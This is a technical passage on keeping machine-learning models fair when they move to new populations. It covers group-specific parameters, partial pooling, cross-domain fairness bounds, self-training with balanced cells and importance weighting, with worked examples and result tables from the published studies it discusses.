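Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a later test on medical images from real demographic groups in *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts*. They kept the representation from an ordinary shared network and trained a separate classifier on it for each group, using only that group's data. The table gives AUC in percent, averaged over three runs.

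| Dataset and attribute | Overall AUC, shared → separate | Worst group's AUC | Gap between best and worst groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard-GF (glaucoma), gender | 81.6 → 84.4 | 80.5 → 84.2 | 2.4 → 0.4 |
| Harvard-GF (glaucoma), race | 82.6 → 84.8 | 78.1 → 80.4 | 6.6 → 7.2 |
| Ham10000 (skin lesions), gender | 84.1 → 83.6 | 82.8 → 82.2 | 2.8 → 3.1 |
| Ham10000 (skin lesions), age | 84.1 → 83.9 | 75.1 → 73.7 | 13.1 → 14.7 |

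Tan and colleagues attribute the contrast to group sizes, which are equal or nearly equal in Harvard-GF and unbalanced in Ham10000. The datasets also cover different diseases, so group size may not fully explain the contrast. The second row shows that separate classifiers can perform better for the worst-off group and still widen the gap, because they are not trained for parity.

### Partial pooling

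Borrowing data is one way to place a model between fully shared and fully separate. A more general way is to write each group's parameters as a shared part plus a correction:

θ_g = θ₀ + δ_g

Training then minimises

total loss over all groups + λ × sum of ‖δ_g‖²

A very large λ forces every correction to zero and leaves one shared model, while λ = 0 gives separate models. The penalty has the same form as the one Lan and Huan used to keep a target model close to its source, but with groups in place of domains. When a developer adapts a source model, θ₀ can start from the source weights.

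The effect is easiest to see when the parameter is a simple average. If λ = 400, the loss is squared error and θ₀ is fixed, the best estimate for a group with n examples is

n / (n + 400) × the group's own average + 400 / (n + 400) × the shared average

Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose 30% of all patients with a certain symptom have a disease, but 50% of those in one group's data do.

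| Examples from the group | Weight on the group's own data | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 34% |
| 400 | 0.50 | 40% |
| 2,000 | 0.83 | 47% |

Borrowed data can produce the same weights. For an average, 8,000 outside examples at θ = 0.05 count as 400.

The right constant is the variance between individuals divided by the variance between groups. With a shared rate of 30%, the variance between individuals is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21, so a constant of 400 suits groups whose true rates typically differ from the shared rate by about 2.3 percentage points. If the true rates typically differed by 10 points, the constant would be 21, and a group with 100 examples would get a weight of 0.83 instead of 0.20.

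Too strong a penalty therefore harms the small groups that separate parameters should help. If the true rate in the group with 100 examples is 50%, the estimate of 34% still has four-fifths of the shared model's error. Developers can choose λ by cross-validation, but they should check each group's validation loss, because the majority dominates the average loss.

### Separate normalisation layers

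In a large pretrained network, a developer can give groups their own version of a few small components and share the rest. Batch normalisation layers are a natural choice because they have few parameters. Such a layer rescales each feature x by

γ × (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ and σ are the feature's mean and standard deviation in the current batch, and training sets γ and β. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FairAdaBN*, calculate μ and σ separately for each group and learn a separate γ and β. All groups share the convolutional layers, which detect patterns in the image. If one group's photographs are darker, for example, separate normalisation can bring their features onto the same scale as everyone else's.

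Xu and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained network on two collections of skin images. They compared light and dark skin in Fitzpatrick-17k, and women and men in ISIC 2019. The full method adds a penalty on differences between groups in how often the model predicts each diagnosis.

| Model | Fitzpatrick-17k accuracy | Equalized odds gap, points | ISIC 2019 accuracy | Equalized odds gap, points |
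|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 87.5% | 10.5 | 92.5% | 6.0 |
| Separate network for each group | 86.3% | 9.7 | 92.4% | 7.4 |
| Separate normalisation only | 87.2% | 9.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Separate normalisation and penalty | 84.7% | 7.7 | 89.1% | 4.8 |

Separate normalisation alone made little difference. The full method had the smallest gaps but lost about 3 points of accuracy on each dataset. Its gap on Fitzpatrick-17k also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 points, which was larger than the improvement. With a different network design, DenseNet, accuracy fell by 7 points. About 30% of the Fitzpatrick images showed people with dark skin, yet they were the better-served group, so developers can't assume that the smaller group needs its own parameters.

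*Harvard Glaucoma Fairness* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2023) proposed a related method, Fair Identity Normalization, which learns the statistics used to normalise each group's features. When Tan and colleagues tested it on five image datasets, its overall performance was lower than that of an ordinary shared model in nine of ten comparisons. On Harvard-GF, it narrowed the AUC gap between men and women from 2.36 to 2.05 points but widened the gap between races from 6.58 to 8.01.

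### Separate filters in face recognition

Separate parameters have had a clearer benefit in face recognition. In *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2020) multiply a shared convolutional filter elementwise by a separate mask for each group, and learn how strongly to weight each filter's output for each group.

Training determines which layers need separate masks for each group. Every convolutional layer starts with one mask per group, and the method repeatedly measures how similar each layer's masks are. If their average similarity exceeds a set threshold, the method replaces them with their mean, so all groups share the layer. Later training can make the masks differ again.

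The network was trained on 1.3 million photographs with roughly equal numbers of people from four racial groups, and tested on another collection. The task was to decide whether two photographs show the same person.

| Model | White | Black | East Asian | South Asian | Standard deviation across groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared network | 96.2% | 94.0% | 93.7% | 94.7% | 1.11 |
| Group-adaptive network | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0.58 |

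The differences shrank because accuracy rose for the three worse-served groups and stayed the same for white people. Training also penalized differences in how tightly each group's representations cluster, which may account for part of the gain. But when the researchers assigned people to groups at random, the standard deviation was 1.03 and average accuracy was slightly below the shared network's, so most of the benefit depended on correct group information.

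### FairLoRA

FairLoRA, which Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *FairFedMed*, adapts LoRA, the low-rank method from the previous section, to separate groups. For group g, the adapted weight matrix is

W + U S_g V

where W is the frozen source matrix. All groups share U and V, whose columns and rows set the directions in which the correction can act. Each group has its own S_g, a set of singular values that determine how strongly the correction acts in each direction. At rank 12, a 768 by 768 matrix needs 18,432 shared numbers and 12 singular values for each group. Every training example updates U and V, but only members of group g update S_g.

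In the general form above, the shared part is W + U S̄ V, where S̄ is the average of the groups' singular values, and the correction is

δ_g = U (S_g − S̄) V

FairLoRA limits this correction by giving it very few free parameters rather than by penalising its size. Groups can use the shared directions to different degrees, but no group can add its own. That may matter for small groups, because the majority, such as the 77% of patients in the eye dataset who are white, has the most influence on which directions the model learns.

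Li and colleagues tested FairLoRA in federated learning, where hospitals train a model together without exchanging patient records. They adapted CLIP to detect glaucoma in eye scans and to diagnose chest X-rays. The glaucoma scans came from 16,681 patients at one hospital and were split into three artificial sites, while the X-rays came from two real sources. PromptFL, one of the methods they compared, trains only the text prompt that accompanies each image. The table shows two of the test sites, with race as the sensitive attribute.

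| Test site | Method | Asian AUC | Black AUC | White AUC | Equal opportunity gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye scans, third site | PromptFL | 72.5 | 73.2 | 75.0 | 9.7 |
| Eye scans, third site | FairLoRA | 81.9 | 71.0 | 78.8 | 28.0 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | PromptFL | 78.4 | 70.9 | 81.7 | 21.1 |
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC-CXR | FairLoRA | 83.9 | 82.3 | 85.6 | 6.4 |

On the chest X-rays, FairLoRA performed better for every group and came much closer to parity. On the eye scans, it had the highest overall AUC, 3.1 points above the next best method. But at the third site it performed worse than PromptFL for Black patients, and its equal opportunity gap was nearly three times as large. The gap was also larger at the second site (19.8 points versus 15.0).

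The comparison with PromptFL doesn't isolate the effect of separate singular values, because FairLoRA also trains far more of the model. Adding ordinary LoRA to PromptFL raised the overall AUC on the eye scans by about 3 points. FairLoRA did better still, and its training was more stable.

A more direct test suggests that the separate values matter little after training. Li and colleagues tested this on three-dimensional eye scans by replacing each patient's own singular values with an average weighted by group size. The AUC fell from 84.4 to 83.7 for Asian patients and from 78.9 to 78.7 for Black patients, and rose from 83.2 to 83.3 for white patients.

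### Choose the shared or separate model for each group

Some groups may do better with separate parameters and others without them. Tan and colleagues first train a representation that makes the groups easy to tell apart, the opposite of what LAFTR's adversary does, and then train a classifier for each group. They use validation data to choose whether each group gets its own classifier or the ordinary shared model.

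One selection rule gives each group the model that performs better on that group's validation data. Another picks the combination of models with the smallest gap between groups, provided no group does worse than it would with the shared model. On Ham10000, the method raised the worst age group's AUC from 75.1 to 76.0 and narrowed the gap from 13.1 to 12.2 points, whereas plain separate classifiers had made both worse.

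The two rules can disagree. In one run on Harvard-GF, the better-served gender had an AUC of 83.1 with its own classifier and 82.0 with the shared model, while the other gender had 82.2 with its own classifier. The second rule assigned the shared model to the better-served gender. This left a gap of only 0.15 points between the genders, but half the patients missed out on an improvement. A hospital that wants the best diagnosis for everyone would prefer the first rule.

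Both rules rely on validation data that resembles the population the model will serve, and Tan and colleagues warn that the selection may fail after a large distribution shift. A developer who reuses a model should therefore make the choice using labelled data from the target domain. Small validation sets also cause mistakes. In another run, the first rule chose the shared model for a group whose own classifier did better on the test data.

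### Objections to using the group in decisions

Separate parameters require each person's group at prediction time, and that record may be missing or wrong. The model can then use the shared part, θ₀, or an average of the groups' parameters, as in the FairLoRA test, or it can estimate the group. When Gong and colleagues used predicted race instead of recorded race, the standard deviation across groups rose from 0.58 to 0.79, still better than the shared network's 1.11. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (Cai, Khalili and Zhang, 2025) avoids the problem by learning to assign people to separate classifiers without any sensitive attribute.

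Using group membership may also be unlawful disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act (42 U.S.C. § 2000e-2(l)) forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An employer would therefore take a serious legal risk by screening applicants with separate parameters or thresholds for men and women.

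The rules for lending depend on the attribute. Under 12 CFR § 1002.6(b)(9), a creditor may not consider race or sex unless another law permits or requires it. But 12 CFR § 1002.6(b)(2) allows a statistically sound credit scoring system to use age, as long as age doesn't count against an applicant who is 62 or older.

Wang and colleagues reply that in fields such as medicine, the duty to avoid harm can favour using group membership, since a group-blind model may misdiagnose one group more often. This ethical argument doesn't settle what the law allows. Dwork and colleagues warn that someone could use decoupled classifiers to discriminate deliberately by choosing a bad joint loss. Developers who can't use group membership in decisions can still train with a fairness penalty.

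People also belong to several groups at once. Two sexes, four racial groups and three age bands make 24 combinations, so 2,400 examples give an average of only 100 each, and partial pooling with a constant of 400 would give each combination's own data a weight of 0.20. A developer can instead add separate corrections:

θ = θ₀ + δ_sex + δ_race + δ_age

If the groups are equal in size, each sex has 1,200 examples and each racial group has 600, so the weights rise to roughly 0.75 and 0.60. The sum leaves out any effect specific to a combination, such as a symptom that means something different in older Black women. *FairNet* (2025) takes a similar approach inside a network, with a separate LoRA module for each attribute and a detector that switches it on. Cai and colleagues describe an alternative by Ustun, Liu and Parkes, who use a decision tree to choose which attributes to split on.

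Separate parameters for combinations of attributes can work with enough data. Gong and colleagues trained their face recognition network on eight groups defined by race and gender. Average accuracy rose from 97.0% to 98.2%, and the standard deviation across groups fell from 0.69 to 0.56. FairLoRA, by contrast, handles only one attribute at a time.

A new domain may contain groups that the source data lacked. If every group has a fully separate classifier, a new group has none to use. Partial pooling starts the new group on the shared model and gives the group's own data more weight as labels arrive. The shared model may still work poorly for that group, so the developer needs to measure its error rates on the group before relying on it.

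A category such as "Asian" may cover different populations in two countries, so a correction learned for that group in the source domain may be wrong in the target domain. Most of the experiments above trained and tested on data from the same sources, so they don't show how well such corrections transfer. A developer with labelled target data can compare three versions of the model for each group: one with the source correction, one with a new correction and one with no correction.

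## Align groups across domains when target labels are scarce

Choosing between shared and separate parameters requires labelled target data, but a developer may have only a few dozen target labels, or none. Labelled source data can partly make up for the shortage if the model learns to treat each group alike in both domains. Schumann and colleagues do this with a small labelled sample from the target domain. An and colleagues train without target labels and use the model to label the target data. Both methods need group records in the target domain.

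### A bound built from matching cells

Schumann and colleagues proved a bound on the gap that a model can have in a new domain. The version for false positive rates, which they call "equal opportunity", concerns only people whose true label is negative:

target gap ≤ source gap + ½d₀ + ½d₁ + sampling term + error terms

Here d₀ and d₁ are the distances between the source and target domains for the negatives in groups 0 and 1, respectively. For each group, ½d is the largest difference between the two domains in how often a pair of permitted classifiers disagrees, so it lies between 0 and 1.

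The distances limit how much each group's false positive rate can change between domains. One possible pair of classifiers is the model and one that always predicts "negative". Among true negatives, these two disagree exactly when the model produces a false positive, so the rate can't change by more than ½d. Suppose the screening model has a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups at the source. If healthy people in group 1 look different at the target and their rate rises to 0.25 while the other group's stays at 0.10, the gap between groups is 0.15, and ½d₁ must be at least 0.15.

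For equalized odds, the bound adds the distances for all four group-label cells, plus error terms that are small only if a single classifier predicts well in every cell of both domains. For false positives alone, these terms can be zero, because a classifier that always predicts negative makes no errors on people whose true label is negative. The terms are unnecessary for equalized odds too. Everyone in a cell has the same true label, so the argument above limits the change in each true positive rate without them.

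The sampling term is too large for the bound to certify fairness. A gap in false positive rates can't exceed 1, but for a linear classifier with ten features and 95% confidence, the term is about 12 with 50 examples per cell and still about 1.2 with 10,000. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) argues more broadly that methods for bounding performance in the target domain don't guarantee fairness there. The bound is more useful as a guide to what training should reduce.

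Schumann and colleagues tested that guidance on artificial data with 900 majority and 100 minority examples. They moved only the minority examples in the target domain and applied a linear classifier trained on the source domain. The fairness gap grew as the minority's negatives moved further from their source positions. When the minority's positives and negatives swapped places, the false positive rate was near 0% for the majority and near 100% for the minority. The bound, without its sampling term, was close to the real gap when the distance was small.

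### Why aligning whole domains can neglect a minority

Ordinary domain adaptation is meant to make the source and target look alike overall. A common version trains an adversary to tell the domains apart and uses the gradient reversal layer described earlier to make that harder. The majority group dominates this comparison.

Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the negatives in both domains. If its false positive rate rises from 0.10 in the source domain to 0.60 in the target while the majority's rate stays at 0.10, the overall rate rises by only 0.05. An adversary that compares whole domains therefore gets a weak signal, even though the gap between the groups is now 0.50. Comparing the minority's negatives separately shows the full change. The bound weights both groups' distances equally, regardless of group size.

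Whole-domain alignment also causes errors when prevalence changes. If 30% of people are positive in the source domain and 50% in the target, a classifier that is perfect in the source accepts 30% of people there. Once the two domains' representations have the same distribution, it also accepts 30% in the target, so at least 20% of people there are positive but rejected. These people may be mostly from one group. Matching each cell with its counterpart avoids this problem but requires target labels.

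### A fairness head and a transfer head

Schumann and colleagues turn the bound into a training objective by giving each part that training can reduce its own loss term:

task loss + λ₁ × difference between groups at the source + λ₂ × (difference between domains in group 0 + difference between domains in group 1)

All the differences compare examples whose true label is negative. The fairness head, which can be an adversary like that of Madras and colleagues, computes the first difference and so reduces the source gap. The transfer head computes the other two and so reduces d₀ and d₁. For equalized odds, a developer would add the same terms for examples whose true label is positive.

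In their experiments, Schumann and colleagues replaced the adversaries with maximum mean discrepancy, the penalty on score distributions described earlier, because they found it more stable. They also applied one transfer penalty to both groups together, using data with equal numbers from each cell.

Balancing the groups stops the majority from dominating, but pooling them can still hide a gap between them. Suppose that at the source, half of each group's negatives score 0.1 and half score 0.9. At the target, all of group 0's negatives score 0.1 and all of group 1's score 0.9. The pooled scores have the same distribution in both domains, so the transfer penalty is zero. The full method in the experiments adds a second fairness head on the target data, which would detect this gap. Anyone who leaves that head out should compare the domains separately within each group.

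### Results with 50 examples per group

The main experiment used the UCI Adult data, which covers more than 40,000 people from the 1994 American census, to predict whether income exceeded $50,000. The source and target "domains" were two sensitive attributes in this one dataset. For example, the source might be race, with records for 1,000 white and 1,000 non-white people, and the target might be gender, with records for 50 women and 50 men. A second experiment used COMPAS data on more than 10,000 defendants. The label was the COMPAS risk score, so the experiment didn't test predictions of actual reoffending.

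The table gives the difference in false positive rate between the target groups, averaged over 30 runs.

| Data and transfer | Examples per target group | Source fairness head only | Target fairness head only | Both fairness heads | Both, plus transfer head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race to gender | 50 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Adult, race to gender | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
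| Adult, gender to race | 50 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult, gender to race | 100 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.044 | 0.040 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 50 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.018 |

With 50 people of each gender, the transfer head cut the gap on Adult from 0.020 to 0.008. With 1,000, the advantage disappeared, as expected once there is enough target data to correct the model directly, but on COMPAS it persisted at 1,000. Transfer from gender to race on Adult gave less consistent results, with no benefit at 100 examples per group.

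These figures are optimistic because each is the smallest gap achieved across the penalty weights tried. A developer would have to choose the weight without knowing which does best on the test data. The results also vary between runs: in the first row, the standard deviation is 0.026 with both fairness heads and 0.009 with the transfer head, so a single run could easily reverse the order.

A larger limitation is that the source and target had the same people and the same task. Penalising the gender gap on Adult also narrowed the gap between races, even without a transfer head. That may not happen when a model moves to a new hospital or country, which this experiment didn't test.

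### Self-training on unlabelled target data

With no target labels, a developer can't sort target examples into cells. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) notes that transfer is then generally impossible without further assumptions. Different shifts could produce the same unlabelled data but require different predictions. Asiaee and Aryan assume group-conditional label shift, while An and colleagues assume that known transformations, such as rotating or brightening an image, can bridge the difference between the domains.

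Their method builds on FixMatch, an existing way to learn from unlabelled images. Each round of training has these steps:

1. Copy the current model. The copy is the teacher, and the model that continues training is the student.
2. Show the teacher a lightly altered version of each source and target image. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, its prediction becomes the image's pseudo-label.
3. Show the student a strongly altered version of the same image, and penalise it for disagreeing with the pseudo-label. This penalty is the consistency loss.
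4. Sort the images into cells by their recorded group and pseudo-label, average the consistency loss within each cell, and give more weight to cells with few confident pseudo-labels.
5. Add the ordinary classification loss and LAFTR's adversarial fairness loss, both computed on labelled source data.

The new part is the fourth step, which gives each cell a weight inversely proportional to its number of confident pseudo-labels. If four cells have 400, 400, 200 and 100 such labels, their weights are 0.125, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.50. Without these weights, most of the training signal would come from the cells that the teacher already handles well.

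The teacher's confidence doesn't always show which cells need more weight. If the task is to classify gender and the teacher confidently mistakes many Black women for men, their images are counted in the cell for Black men. Training then reinforces the mistake, and the weights don't correct it.

### What the theorem guarantees

An and colleagues prove that a version of this procedure limits both error and the equalized odds gap. The theorem has four main assumptions:

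- Every possible image belongs to one cell only, and to the same cell in both domains.
- Within each cell, the transformations connect any small set of images to a set more than three times as common. Correct labels can therefore spread from source images to target images in the same cell.
- The teacher is wrong on less than a third of each cell, and its error rates in any two cells differ by at most γ.
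- The student disagrees with the teacher on at most a share μ of each cell, and μ is no larger than the teacher's error rate in any cell.

Let R be the largest share of any cell on which the student's answer changes under some allowed transformation. The theorem states that

equalized odds gap ≤ 2 / (c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

where the gap is the average of the two differences in error rates. The constant c is larger when the transformations connect more images and the teacher makes fewer errors. With c = 5, γ = 0.05, μ = 0.10 and R = 0.02, the limit is 0.125. Because R is the worst cell's value, training has to make predictions stable in every cell, which is the reason for the weights.

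The theorem covers an even mixture of source and target data. If a model has no gap on the source data, a gap of 0.125 on the mixture corresponds to a gap of 0.25 on the target data. A source gap in the opposite direction would allow a larger target gap.

The theorem also assumes a teacher that is already reasonably accurate and fair on both domains. An and colleagues acknowledge that they don't have one at the start, because the first teacher has learned only from source labels. They update the teacher throughout training in the hope that it improves, so the guarantee doesn't cover the practical method.

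### From UTKFace to FairFace

The main test again uses the gender classifiers from the section on forecasting parity, where LAFTR's equalized odds gap rose from 2.4 points on the source photographs (UTKFace) to 9.8 on the target photographs (FairFace). This first experiment compared white and Black people.

A second experiment compared white and non-white people, using only 5,000 labelled source images and about 53,000 unlabelled target images. The table includes CFair, which is similar to LAFTR but has a separate adversary for each label. The variance column shows how unevenly accuracy is spread across the four cells. All figures come from target test images, and gaps are in percentage points.

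| Method | Accuracy | Variance across cells | Equalized odds gap | Equalized odds gap, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.5% | 5.8 | 9.9 | 6.1 |
| LAFTR | 74.4% | 6.9 | 9.8 | 7.8 |
| LAFTR with whole-domain adversary | 74.3% | 6.3 | 8.3 | 10.3 |
| CFair with whole-domain adversary | 74.6% | 6.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 |
| LAFTR with ordinary FixMatch | 83.9% | 8.2 | 9.3 | 6.6 |
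| An and colleagues, with LAFTR | 85.5% | 2.8 | 5.7 | 7.0 |

In the first experiment, the new method had a gap of 5.7 points, compared with 9.8 for LAFTR, and its accuracy was 11 points higher. CFair with a whole-domain adversary had a slightly smaller gap, at 5.3 points, but an accuracy of only 74.6%. The new method therefore improves on that older combination in accuracy and evenness. Equalized odds compares races separately among women and among men, so a model can have a small gap even if it recognises men of both races much better than women, but the variance shows that difference.

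In the second experiment, the new method again had high accuracy (84.7%) and low variance (2.9), but its equalized-odds gap of 7.0 points was larger than the 6.1 points from ordinary training. The paper's claim that the method outperformed all the others here is therefore wrong for equalized odds. Whole-domain alignment was also unreliable, since it narrowed the gaps of both LAFTR and CFair in the first experiment but widened both in the second.

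The comparison also favours the methods that use target data. An and colleagues used labelled target images to choose the best version of each of these methods, but used source images to choose the ordinary and LAFTR models. A developer with no target labels can't select a model this way.

### Which parts of the method matter

An and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the first experiment.

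| Version | Accuracy | Variance across cells | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.5% | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| No consistency loss on target images | 82.4% | 6.8 | 5.9 |
| No consistency loss on source images | 82.5% | 6.6 | 8.2 |
| Equal weight for every cell | 84.3% | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Teacher fixed at the fair source model | 79.1% | 3.5 | 6.7 |

The second row is the most useful for a developer with little target data. That version trained only on source images, yet it kept about 8 of the 11 points of accuracy gained over LAFTR and nearly all of the reduction in the gap. Most of the benefit on those two measures came from training on strongly altered source images. Adding target images mainly made accuracy more even across cells.

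The choice of transformations also matters. With only cropping and flipping, accuracy fell to 77.3%, although the gap was just 4.3 points. When transformations were tested singly, the largest gaps, 8.2 to 8.8 points, came from changing colour or contrast and from inverting bright pixels. An and colleagues excluded these transformations because they can alter a person's apparent race, which breaks the theorem's assumption that a transformed image stays in its cell. They kept changes to brightness, though these can also alter apparent skin tone.

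They also measured how often the model gave the same answer to two altered versions of the same target image. Cells with higher agreement had higher accuracy, and ordinary FixMatch produced less even agreement than the new method. A developer can calculate this agreement for each group without labels. Low agreement in one group is a warning sign, but high agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because a model can be consistently wrong.

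### From California to other states

Safe transformations are harder to find for tables than for images. An and colleagues trained an income model on about 137,000 census records from California in 2018, with gender as the sensitive attribute, and tested it on the other states. They altered half of each record's ten features. They shifted age, education and working hours within a limited range, replaced features such as place of birth at random, and never changed occupation, class of worker or sex.

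A model that LAFTR had made fair in California became unfair in other states. Self-training reduced the unfairness in most states and raised accuracy slightly. It was also fairer in most states than self-training without balanced cells. An and colleagues say that better transformations for tabular data would probably help.

The method assumes that an altered record keeps its label. That is plausible when the altered value is a person's place of birth, but adding a few working hours each week could move someone across the $50,000 threshold. Similarly, a slight change to a laboratory value in a hospital record could change the diagnosis. Clinicians would need to decide which changes are harmless and whether they are equally harmless in every group.

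### Later tests

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) retested the method in their benchmark, *Face4FairShifts*. They used UTKFace and FairFace again but changed the task to recognising older people. They also kept all target images out of training, so the method couldn't learn from the unlabelled target data it was designed to use. Each collection served as the target in turn, and each gap below is the sum of the two differences in error rates.

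| Groups compared | Method | Accuracy | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men | An and colleagues | 84.2% | 0.119 |
| Women and men | FEDORA | 90.1% | 0.102 |
| Black and non-Black people | An and colleagues | 79.1% | 0.142 |
| Black and non-Black people | FEDORA | 78.5% | 0.133 |

FEDORA, from *Algorithmic Fairness Generalization under Covariate and Dependence Shifts Simultaneously* (2023), needs no target data because it learns to generate synthetic training images that keep the content relevant to the label but randomize the style and sensitive attribute. Its gap was smaller in both comparisons, though the difference between races was slight. Chen Zhao and Xintao Wu worked on both FEDORA and the benchmark, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

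Lin and colleagues argue that UTKFace and FairFace are a weak test of domain shift because both contain ordinary photographs and differ mainly in where the images came from. Their dataset has 100,000 faces in photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. An and colleagues' method reached 78.9% accuracy on this dataset, with a gap of 0.143 between women and men. Both results were worse than on the photographs alone. The retest measured performance on unseen targets, so it does not show whether the original result holds when unlabelled target images are available.

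More recent work supports the reason for weighting cells. An and colleagues had found that ordinary FixMatch most improved the image classes that were already easy, and that their weights helped the difficult ones. In *Learning Fair Domain Adaptation with Virtual Label Distribution*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) report that models also tend to favour easy categories and neglect hard ones in domain adaptation without target labels. Rebalancing improved performance on the worst categories in their tests too. They studied class labels, so the result doesn't show how much rebalancing helps demographic groups.

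### Keep some target labels for checking

A target sample large enough to help training may be far too small to confirm the result. If each group has 40 true negatives and a false positive rate of about 0.10, the 95% margin of error on the gap between the two groups' rates is about 0.13. Such a sample can't distinguish the gap of 0.008 in the Adult experiment from one of 0.10. A margin of 0.02 would take about 1,700 true negatives in each group.

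A developer with only 50 labels per group could use them to train a transfer head, but would have to accept a wide confidence interval until more outcomes arrive. With several hundred per group, it makes sense to reserve most of them for choosing between models and for a final test. The simplest candidate is a model trained on strongly altered source images with balanced cells, since its training uses no target labels. If it does about as well as the more complicated methods on the reserved data, the developer can avoid pseudo-labels and the errors they may reinforce.

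## Reweight the data or reset thresholds for the new population

Self-training depends on harmless ways of altering the inputs, which are hard to find for tabular data. A developer who knows how the population has changed can often use a simpler correction. They can reweight the source data to resemble the target, then train or test on the result, or they can keep the model and choose new thresholds for its scores.

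### Importance weighting

Importance weighting corrects for covariate shift by giving each source example with features x the weight

w(x) = density of x in the target / density of x in the source

For a feature with a few values, the density at each value is the share of people who have it. Suppose a source dataset of 1,000 people is 80% young and 20% old, while the target population is 40% young and 60% old. Each young person gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.80 = 0.5, and each old person gets 0.60 / 0.20 = 3. The 800 young people then count as 400 and the 200 old people as 600, which matches the target's 40/60 split.

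To train on the weighted data, the developer multiplies each example's loss by its weight. To measure fairness, the developer adds up weights instead of counting people. Suppose all 1,000 people belong to one group, and 80 of the young and 60 of the old have a disease. A model detects 72 of the young cases and 36 of the old ones, so its true positive rate at the source is 108 / 140 = 0.77. The estimate for the target is

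(72 × 0.5 + 36 × 3) / (80 × 0.5 + 60 × 3) = 144 / 220 = 0.65

If a second group has a true positive rate of 0.77 at every age, the target population will have an equal opportunity gap of about 0.12 that did not exist in the source population. The mix of ages may change differently in each group, so each group needs its own weights.

With many features, the developer can't count the share of people who have each combination of values, but can instead train a classifier to tell target records from source records. If the classifier gives a source record a probability q of coming from the target, that record's weight is q / (1 − q), multiplied by the number of source records and divided by the number of target records. This method requires target features but no target labels.

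### Effective sample size

Weighting has a cost, because a few heavily weighted people can dominate the result. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

In the example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is 1,000² / 2,000 = 500, so estimates from the weighted data are roughly as precise as estimates from 500 people drawn from the target. Error rates are estimated from even fewer people, and the 140 sick people have an effective sample size of about 86.

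In *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Maia Polo and Vicente (2020) connected this quantity to an error bound for models trained on weighted data. The bound is proportional to 1 / √(effective share of the data), so it is about 41% looser when the effective share is one half. They also proved that adding features cannot raise the effective share in the population. If a second feature, unrelated to age, shifted as much as age did, the effective sample size of the 1,000 people would fall to 250. With ten such features, it would be about one.

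Maia Polo and Vicente recommend selecting or combining features before weighting. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) supports this advice, finding that weights that correct for a shift unrelated to the label increase error. Its method first learns a representation that keeps the information that predicts the label, then calculates weights from it.

### People whom the source never contained

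If some people in the target are unlike anyone in the source, reweighting the source data can't represent them. Suppose the source contains only adults, but children make up 20% of group 1's sick people in the target. The model's true positive rate is 0.80 among adults in both groups, so the weighted data show no gap. But the model might detect none of the sick children or all of them, so group 1's real rate could be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.84. If group 0 has no children, the gap could be as large as 0.16.

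Having only a few source examples of a group is not much better than having none. If two of the 1,000 source people are over 90, and this age group makes up 10% of the target, each of the two gets a weight of 50. The effective sample size falls to about 172, and the estimate for everyone over 90 depends on two people. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) notes that much of the theory assumes the weights are either bounded or known exactly.

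### Use weaker weights when data are scarce

Developers can make the estimates more stable by correcting only part of the shift. Two common ways are to cap the weights or to raise them to a power between 0 and 1. The table shows both methods applied to the example.

| Weights | Young | Old | Effective sample size | Old people's share of the weighted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 20% |
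| Square root of full weights | 0.71 | 1.73 | 832 | 38% |
| Capped at 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 640 | 50% |
| Full | 0.5 | 3 | 500 | 60% |

*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) explains that the best power depends on things the developer doesn't know, such as how severe the shift is and how accurate the estimated weights are. Developers therefore usually choose the power by cross-validation on weighted data.

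Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness*, studied the simpler case in which only group sizes change. Let λ be group 1's share of the weighted training data. Full weighting sets λ to the group's share of the target, and ordinary training leaves it at the share in the source. They bound the extra error at the target by

C₁ × (λ − target share)² + C₂ × (λ² / n₁ + (1 − λ)² / n₀)

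where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of examples from each group, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The first term is the cost of training for the wrong population, and the second is the cost of relying on few examples. The best λ lies between the source and target shares, and it moves towards the source share as the smaller group shrinks.

They tested this on census records in which women made up 1% of the training data and half of the test data. With 500 training records, accuracy was 82.1% without weights, 81.3% with full weights and 82.3% with the intermediate weights. Full weighting did worse than no weighting because it gave about five women half of the total weight, which reduced the effective sample size from 500 to about 20. The intermediate weights barely improved on no weighting, so their main benefit here was avoiding the loss of accuracy from full weighting.

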